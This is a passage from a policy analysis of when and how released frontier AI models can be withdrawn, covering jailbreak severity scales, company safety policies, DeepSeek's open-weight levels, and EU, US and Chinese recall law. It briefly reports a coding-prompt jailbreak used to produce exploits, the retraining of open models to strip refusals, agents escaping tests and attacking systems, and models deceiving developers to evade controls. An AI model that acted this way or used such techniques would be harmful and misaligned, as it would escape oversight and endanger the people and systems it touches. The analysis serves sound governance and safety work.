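| Whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or a long agent task | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working for hundreds of steps can get a model to carry out an attack, while one that gets a single forbidden answer gives the attacker only some information. CNAS's measure of universality also covers several fields, so it would reflect that a jailbreak works for biology as well as hacking, whereas the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks.

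CNAS lists several possible responses and says that higher risk warrants a stronger and faster one. The developer can patch the jailbreak, correct its safeguards more broadly, limit access to users whose identity it has verified, or cut off public access. The government can also protect likely targets, for example by helping them strengthen their security. This resembles the graded approach of O'Brien and colleagues, but CNAS sets no levels or scores, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still choose different responses.

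Its most practical idea is a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on models from across the industry, rate their severity and coordinate the government's response. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. With such a process, Amazon's report would have gone to people who could test it that day.

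### Would either scale have justified the order?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique scores 0 for capability gain, which ends the CJS rating. However, Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the rule that a zero ends the rating matches its own defence almost exactly. If someone rejected the zero, the rating would continue.

A sceptic might give the technique a small score for capability gain, because it helped to produce an exploit, and some points for breadth, because it worked on several flaws. It took several manual steps, which would lower its score for ease. Discoverability was low on 12 June, when few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the technique. Within four days the press had published the words "fix this code", which would have raised discoverability to the maximum. The public dispute over the jailbreak thus made it more severe on this scale,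 but no level of the scale calls for withdrawal.

CNAS's axes also support a mild response. The technique worked on one kind of task, needed manual work and produced results that other models could match. CNAS mentions reports that several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, which would be stronger evidence of diffusion if their methods were similar. A patch would have been enough, and the dispute ended with one.

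Both scales can be used only when somebody has the facts. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government had a report that worried it, Anthropic had a demonstration it did not find worrying, and they had no agreed way to find out who was right. The most useful test would have been to give Fable 5 Amazon's prompt with code containing flaws that only Mythos could find. If Fable 5 had found them, the capability gain would have been high and there would have been a serious case for taking it offline.

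Anthropic could have reduced the risk while running that test. It can adjust its safety margin, and it already had a way to pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Sending all security-related coding requests there for a few days would have annoyed many programmers, but it would have kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic would have had to offer this restriction, and the government would have had to accept it as an answer to its 90-minute demand.

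## What developers have committed to in advance

Most leading AI developers have published safety policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies deal with the decision to release a model, although they are also the obvious place for a developer to say when it would withdraw one.

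### Rules for holding back a release

Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Cohere's has neither. METR defines the deployment conditions as a commitment to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability emerges before the company has suitable safeguards. This mainly describes models that have not yet been released. Withdrawing a model already in use is not among the nine common elements METR identifies in the policies. Yet many of the policies call for tests after release, which could reveal a reason to withdraw a model.

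Under its rules, OpenAI holds back a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, but promises only a review if those safeguards fail after release.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate.

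Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. The threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may not meet this condition. Ratings on Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks also depend on what other models already make possible.

Two companies do address models already in use. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allows for a temporary full shutdown if keeping a system running would materially increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. This is a withdrawal rule, but it gives no measure of likelihood. Elsewhere the framework includes numerical thresholds, which xAI says it "may utilize".

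Anthropic's policy at the time, version 2.2, was more specific. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve stopgap measures that gave the same protection as the required safeguards. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would take the model out of service and replace it with a less capable one until the required safeguards were ready. The rule had no deadline and depended on Anthropic's own finding that the model had crossed a threshold.

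### How a company can change its own rules

All twelve policies provide for their own revision, so a company can rewrite a commitment that has become inconvenient instead of breaking it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with stricter safeguards than the one before, and promised to define each level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy still lacked a full definition of ASL-4. It gave general capability thresholds for that level but not the promised "warning sign evaluations", which would have shown that a model was getting close to them.

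Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It had published a marked-up copy showing the changes, but the main list of revisions on its website did not mention that it had dropped this promise. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny.

The criticism is fair, even though Anthropic hid nothing. The company had good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before anybody had experience with one. But it dropped the promise seven months before Claude Opus 4 would have tested it, and few outsiders noticed. A company could reduce this problem by announcing each weakened commitment separately and keeping the old rule in force for a fixed period, so that it could not change a trigger just before the trigger is met.

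### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its policy took effect without the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

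The main argument for the change is that if Anthropic pauses while an equally capable competitor continues, the dangerous ability reaches the world at about the same time, and Anthropic loses influence over how the industry handles it. Another argument is that if Anthropic would not have kept the pledge under pressure, the public was better off knowing.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main weakness of the new position is that it allows for a pause mostly when a company's lead is long enough that it could stop for two months and still be ahead. Leading developers are usually close together, so the exemption from pausing would apply most of the time, and Anthropic judges whether its own lead is significant.

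The same reasoning would weaken a promise to withdraw a released model. Customers who lose a service can switch to a competitor the same day, so a company unwilling to fall behind has an even stronger motive to keep selling the model.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway, pausing general releases of new frontier models and postponing the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

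Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied in January with progress on safety and security. This is a loose condition for resuming, because he gave no measure of what would satisfy him.

The announcement also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. UNN cites a METR study published in November, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. The wait gives staff time to find faults in a model before they use it to build its successor. A fault found later may need correcting in several models, because versions that the faulty model helped to build may share it.

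Fourteen days is short compared with the 60 to 90 that Amodei himself recommends, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors. If a company produced a new model every six months and all its research stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, and 90 days by half. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep using the previous model. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

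The announcement is more credible because it told new shareholders about costly delays 11 days after Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The pause is good evidence that a company can still stop under commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about the value of written policies, because Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause and then paused at its own discretion.

Amodei named one circumstance in which Anthropic would stop altogether. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company can check what it believes, so this is a statement of intent rather than a trigger.

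### OpenAI's revised rules

In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face attack. The journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that on 18 November OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment. In that account, OpenAI said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

This fills a gap, because the 2025 framework focused on release, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The August rule that staff should pause a run unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes is also more precise than anything in the older framework. But both the rule and the pause apply only to OpenAI's own training and testing. If a customer's agent had done the same thing in November, OpenAI would instead have had to decide whether to cut off one account or the whole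 model.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It matters more than another American policy would, because DeepSeek gives away the weights of its models. A year earlier, the company had released its V3.2 model apparently without any safety testing, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained, though it may have run tests without disclosing them. Chinese companies usually published no results. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

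The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its unreleased model with the strongest open-weight model and with the most capable models overall, most of which are closed. It uses the result to assign the model to one of three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
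|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, strict measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

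At L3, DeepSeek must be able to show that the risk remaining after its safety measures is some distance below its red line, which is the amount of risk it considers unacceptable. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek can't show this, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

Rating each area separately prevents a mediocre average from hiding one dangerous skill. A model might trail its competitors at mathematics and writing but match the best closed model at breaking into computer systems. It would then be rated L3 for cyberattacks, and the L3 conditions would apply to its weights regardless of its other scores.

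凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also tests more than ability. Its three kinds of test cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the protective measures work. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so is less dangerous than one that deceives them unprompted. Evidence about inclination is of limited reassurance for open-weight models, though, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to behave differently.

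DeepSeek may approve a model for its website and API but refuse to publish the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because downloaded copies don't include them.

Testing the model with its online filters switched off is the right way to start, but it may still make the model look safer than it is, because the refusals it learned in training remain. Transformer calls the guardrails on open-weight models "trivial to remove". A stricter test would have DeepSeek's staff retrain a copy to stop refusing and then measure what it can do.

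### Who draws DeepSeek's red lines

The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Outside experts may join when necessary. Giving a named body the power to approve a release is clearer than what many companies offer. However, several of these teams want the product to ship. DeepSeek also keeps the record of the safety margin to itself, so an outsider could see that it had published an L3 model but not how large the margin was.

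DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. No company has a better method for some of these risks, but this basis leaves the committee a lot of freedom in borderline cases.

A model's level can also change when other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in January that matches the best closed model at cyberattacks. It is L3, and the weights stay private. By May, competitors have released stronger closed models, so DeepSeek's model may now be L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to show the same margin. If another company then publishes the weights of an even better model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although its capabilities haven't changed since January.

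Part of this makes sense, as it does for Anthropic's jailbreak scale. But if every open-weight developer used the same rule, a single careless release would lower the requirements for all the others. DeepSeek could prevent that by adding a fixed limit in each area, such as a particular kind of attack the model must not be able to carry out, whatever else is on the market.

So far the policy has not led DeepSeek to withhold any model's weights. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, which it believes support research, transparency and society's defences. The policy will face its first real test when DeepSeek has an L3 model that customers want to download.

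### Why open weights leave no second chance

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot restrict or switch off the copies that other people run. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially. Businesses installed it on their own machines, and cloud companies sold access to it without DeepSeek's involvement, as Inc. Russia notes. If DeepSeek had found a serious fault in R1 a month later, it could have closed its own service and published a warning, but those companies could have kept running the model.

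After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy was eventually taken down, but Transformer reports that the model still circulates widely.

For an open-weight model, every trigger in a withdrawal plan has to become a condition for release. The developer of a closed model can set a threshold, such as three similar failures at unrelated companies, and withdraw the model once it is reached. That evidence would come too late to withdraw an open-weight model, so its developer has to look for the same failures in tests before release and leave a margin for what the tests miss. This is a strong argument for DeepSeek's safety margin, and for holding an open model to a stricter standard than an equally capable closed one.

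Releasing a model in stages can recover some of the lost evidence. DeepSeek could offer an L2 model through its API for a few months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Until then, it could still withdraw the model, and it would learn how real users and attackers behave. The trial would miss attackers who waited for the weights, and any use that the API's filters blocked.

A developer can also remove a dangerous ability before releasing a model. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to assist cyberattacks, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This protects the public only if the ability is hard to restore, and someone with enough computing power and examples of attacks might restore it by retraining the model.

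### How long a withdrawal keeps an ability out of reach

Open-weight models also limit what a developer achieves by withdrawing a closed model. Estimates put the best open models about four months behind the best closed models overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. After that lag, anyone can download a model with roughly the same capabilities as the withdrawn one.

Open models are estimated to catch up four to seven months after a closed model's release, so the later a developer withdraws the closed model, the less time it gains. If a developer withdraws a model in its first week because it is too good at cyberattacks, it may keep that ability from the public for nearly all of that time. On these estimates, withdrawing it after three months gains one to four months, and withdrawing it after seven gains nothing. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, so open models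 might match its cyber skills between January and April 2027.

Even a withdrawal that gains only a few months could give defenders time to repair the most exposed systems, provided they keep access to the model themselves. PHP's developers published fixes about ten weeks after researchers found an exploitable flaw in August, and Anthropic had Fable 5 back on the market with a new classifier in 19 days, both well within four months.

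These estimates are averages and can be too high or too low in a particular case. An open model may catch up early on one dangerous skill while remaining well behind on others, or a closed model may make a jump that takes others a year to reproduce. A closed model with strong filters may also give an attacker less help than a weaker open model with none, in which case the attacker would already be using the open one. If a competitor sells an equally capable closed model with weaker filters, withdrawing the first one gains no time.

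If other open-weight developers adopted DeepSeek's policy, it would help keep the gap between open-weight models and the frontier from closing, because its strictest conditions apply to models that have caught up. It would do less to widen the gap, since a model four months behind the frontier is at most L2, and DeepSeek can publish it with the committee's approval.

The gap hardly matters for the other reasons to withdraw a model. If a model gives wrong answers to hospitals or encourages users' delusions, withdrawing it protects them regardless of what other people can download elsewhere. The objection that "someone else will release it anyway" applies to dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify keeping an unreliable product available.

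### The argument from competition

Developers often argue that restraint by one company or country only helps the others. Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework includes a version of this argument. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

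Those conditions make OpenAI's clause better than a silent exemption, but companies can still weaken each other's safety standards by citing one another's releases. When it criticised DeepSeek in 2025, Transformer argued that an untested release from China strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners, because one more dangerous model seems to make little difference if such models are going to exist anyway.

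Companies could agree on the same triggers, so that the first to stop doesn't lose its lead. Suppose company A reaches a dangerous level of ability three months before company B. If only A has to stop for four months, it ends up a month behind. If both have to stop for four months at that level, both are delayed, but A resumes three months before B and keeps its lead.

A shared threshold works less well when the fault is in one company's released model. Company A withdraws its model, B has no reason to withdraw its own, and some of A's customers leave for good. The threshold helps A only because B would have to do the same if its own model had such a fault. If both companies have faults about equally often, their losses roughly even out over time, but a company in financial trouble may not survive its first loss. The mutual insurance fund that O'Brien and colleagues suggested would suit this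 case better than a shared threshold alone.

DeepSeek's policy weakens but does not refute the claim that Chinese developers will never accept limits. DeepSeek has promised only to withhold downloads of frontier models, and could still sell access to them. If it closed its best models, Alibaba and Moonshot AI would still offer open ones to customers who need to keep their data in-house. DeepSeek therefore faces much the same pressure as Anthropic, from competitors in its own country.

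Shared triggers also require each company to know that the others are keeping to them, which is harder than agreeing on a number. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. A competitor that had promised to act on the same kind of incident would have believed for four months that Google had nothing to report. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices independently, which gives competitors a better reason to trust its word. In November Amodei went further and called for mandatory tests by government agencies or outside organisations.

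## What the law requires, and who can order a withdrawal

Some AI laws require a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Others let an authority restrict a model or take it off the market. The European Union has both kinds for the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York have reporting rules, but there is no US federal law designed for withdrawing a model.

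### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
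- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad, but "irreversible" narrows it for infrastructure. A developer could argue that a blackout lasting a few hours, though serious, was reversible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats a disruption as serious if it results in an imminent threat, and treats irreversibility as a separate test.

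That guidance does not settle the matter for frontier models because it covers only Article 73, as another law firm, Freshfields, points out. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps run a power grid. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the main duties for those systems until at least December 2027. Even then, according to Latham & Watkins, infrastructure operators would under the draft guidance report most incidents under their own sector's rules and only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

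Under Article 55, developers of frontier models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, not to the models inside them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies a related mismatch: the Act describes the systemic risks of models in terms of "major accidents", not harm to one person. The Act alone therefore doesn't make clear whether developers must report a single death linked to a model.

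### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice answers that question. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk, which sets these deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
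|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause. The initial report has to describe the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. Allowing this delay is sensible, because the companies involved in the FAA outage were still disputing its cause weeks afterwards. The developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

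The reporting period starts on the day the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. Even so, the rule would have shortened some recent delays. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August 2026, but the company did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. If the break-in had been at an EU agency, the five-day limit would have required a report to the AI Office by 17 August.

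The Code also requires a developer, before release, to define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests and for safeguards that people might get around. If the risk becomes unacceptable, or foreseeably will soon, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding.

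The developer's report to the AI Office must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer has to reassess the model. This is close to the "national security case" proposed in 2025, in which any event that undermined a safety claim would count as an incident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the Code's only deadline for the reassessment is a "reasonable amount of time", and the developer judges whether the result is acceptable, so withdrawal still depends on a company deciding against its own product.

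### How the Commission can act

The Commission does not have to wait for the developer. It can use several powers, each with its own test.

| Measure | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, by a majority of its members | Reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk |
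| Request for information | The Commission | The legal basis and purpose of the request |
| Evaluation of the model | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states | That the information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or that it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request for safeguards | The Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, arising from an evaluation |
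| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | The Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim measure | The Commission | Urgency because of a risk of serious damage, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act |

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which is 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. Under Article 90, the panel must give the facts and its reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It can also act without one, usually by first asking for documents under Article 91.

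For an evaluation under Article 92, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. This matters because a model might recognise a test, and a developer with those logs could train it on the Commission's questions.

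Article 93 sets an oddly loose test for withdrawal. The Commission must carry out an evaluation before asking a developer for safeguards against a systemic risk, but not before asking it to withdraw the model. In practice the Commission would probably want an evaluation first, because the developer could challenge the decision in court. Although withdrawal is framed as a request, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring it. A fine takes time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

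The Commission can act faster by ordering an interim measure, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. However, it can do this only if a breach of the law is likely; danger alone is not enough. A developer could follow every rule and still release a model that fails badly. The Commission might argue that continuing to sell such a model breaches the duty to reduce systemic risks, but it would have to do so during an emergency.

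The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes back or disables one that customers already have. A developer can do both for a model behind an API by closing the API, but can only withdraw an open-weight model, not recall it.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

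The European Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The detailed procedures for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

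The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says more than 30 companies received them, but dates them to 1 September. Mätzler, a compliance lawyer, is probably more reliable on the date.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. It acted on the advice of the scientific panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.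 A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. No evaluation, interim measure or request to withdraw a model has become public.

These cases will test the scope of the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The Commission has a stronger argument about risk assessment, because it would not require the escaped model to be on sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

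### State laws and a federal gap

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main duties come from the states. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares laws in California and New York. Both states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, it lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

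- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an authority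 such as the police within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to California's, but it requires a report within 72 hours. Its penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. EU penalties can be far larger, at 3% of annual sales, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

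Zhang and colleagues describe publication requirements, reporting requirements and fines, but no power to order a model's withdrawal. A state can fine a developer that hides an incident or breaks its own published framework. If the framework allows a dangerous model to stay on sale, these rules give the state little to enforce.

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The federal government has so far used only export control to force a withdrawal, in its order against Fable 5.

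### China's emergency rules

Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as events to monitor and prevent.

In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed guidelines. They sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and apply the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. These phases closely match the four stages that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for deployment corrections. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor prompts and answers automatically and act quickly on emergencies. Zhang and colleagues go further and recommend that companies suspend public and internal access to critically dangerous models, but this is not Chinese law.

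The government's legal power comes mainly from the Interim Measures of August 2023, which cover AI services for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

Chinese regulators have also limited the use of an AI agent that nobody could withdraw. The open-source agent, OpenClaw, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. After China's computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data, regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Copies elsewhere kept running, but the restriction covered many of the places where a failure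 would do the most harm. Other governments could restrict open-weight models in power grids or hospitals in the same way.

### A power failure, worked through

Suppose a developer has released a closed model and signed the EU Code. On Monday 11 January 2027, an agent running on the model misreads an instruction in a grid operator's control software and disconnects several substations. Two million people lose power for nine hours, and a patient dies at home when a ventilator stops. The operator tells the developer on Tuesday. The table shows what would follow in each place if the failure happened there.

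| Place | Who must report, and by when | Who could order what |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The operator tells its national authority within 24 hours. The developer tells the AI Office and national authorities by 14 January if the disruption was irreversible, or by 22 January because of the death. | The Commission could request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, or order an interim measure if it finds a likely breach of the Act. |
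| California | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services by 27 January if this is a critical safety incident, or alerts an authority within 24 hours of finding an imminent risk to life. | The attorney general could seek a fine for a violation. |
| New York | The developer tells the state within 72 hours if the incident meets the law's definition. | The state could seek a fine for a violation. |
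| US government | No AI-specific law requires a report from the developer. | The government could try another export-control order. |
| China | The operator and developer follow the emergency rules for the incident's severity. | Regulators could suspend a public service that violates the Interim Measures, or stop state-owned companies from using the model. |

The operator's 24-hour reporting duty in the EU comes from a separate directive on critical services, as A&O Shearman explains. The operator would report to the authority that oversees the grid, which may have no reason to suspect the AI model, so the AI Office might learn of the model's role only from the developer. If engineers could restore power simply by reconnecting the substations, the developer could reasonably argue that nothing irreversible had happened to the grid, which would give it eight more days to report. The deadline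 should not depend on that argument when the fault could recur at another operator the next morning.

The American definitions fit this case less well. The agent had permission to operate the substations and made a mistake, so the developer could deny having lost control of the model. The damage might exceed $1 billion without counting as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, because the agent's mistake was not a cyberattack. The law might therefore not cover the infrastructure failure that O'Brien and colleagues list first among their three examples. An order like the one against Fable 5 would also fit poorly, because it would bar foreign nationals from using the model but let the American grid operator keep using it.

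In China, the state owns the big grid companies, so the government could order them to disconnect the model without using AI law. A grid operator anywhere could disconnect its own copy of the software, and would probably do so before any regulator acted. But only the developer, or an authority with power over the developer, could protect other operators that use the same model.

### The case for recall powers, and the fear of abuse

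The main argument for a legal recall power is that companies have good reasons to delay a withdrawal and can rewrite their own promises. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as a reason to make such commitments binding. In November, civil society groups made a related demand, urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the AI Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

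The fear of political use is also well founded. China's assessments before release require models to uphold "core socialist values", so the same process can screen for both dangerous faults and unwelcome opinions. In the United States, Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon raised suspicions that the order against Fable 5 was politically motivated. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. An EU order to withdraw an American model would bring the same accusation, even if good evidence supported it.

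Refusing to create a recall power would not prevent this kind of abuse. The US government had no such power in June and used export controls instead, without setting criteria for the model's return. A dedicated law can limit what officials may order and require them to give reasons that a court can check. The EU's rules do some of this, but they provide fewer explicit protections against interim measures, the power most open to misuse, than against fines. A developer facing a fine can see the Commission's file and has at least three weeks to respond. The Commission can impose an interim measure before either of these steps, and the article that allows it sets no end date.

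Officials may also lack the expertise to use the power well. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A regulator that cannot run its own tests has to choose between the developer's account and a critic's, as US officials did in June.

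The case for a recall power is stronger than the case against it, provided an emergency order expires after a few days unless the authority shows its evidence to an independent reviewer. The order should also restrict only the uses that pose the danger. After the power failure, a ban on using the model in grid control would deal with the immediate risk and let other customers keep using it while investigators found out whether the fault could occur elsewhere.

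## How to set a trigger in advance

None of the company policies or laws sets a numerical threshold at which a released model must be withdrawn. A developer can work one out before release by comparing the harm a withdrawal would prevent with the losses it would cause.

### A decision rule

The rule needs four estimates:

- *p*, the probability that the fault is real
- *L*, the loss if the developer does nothing
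- *r*, the share of that loss that withdrawal would avert
- *C*, the cost of withdrawal, including the harm to customers who lose the service.

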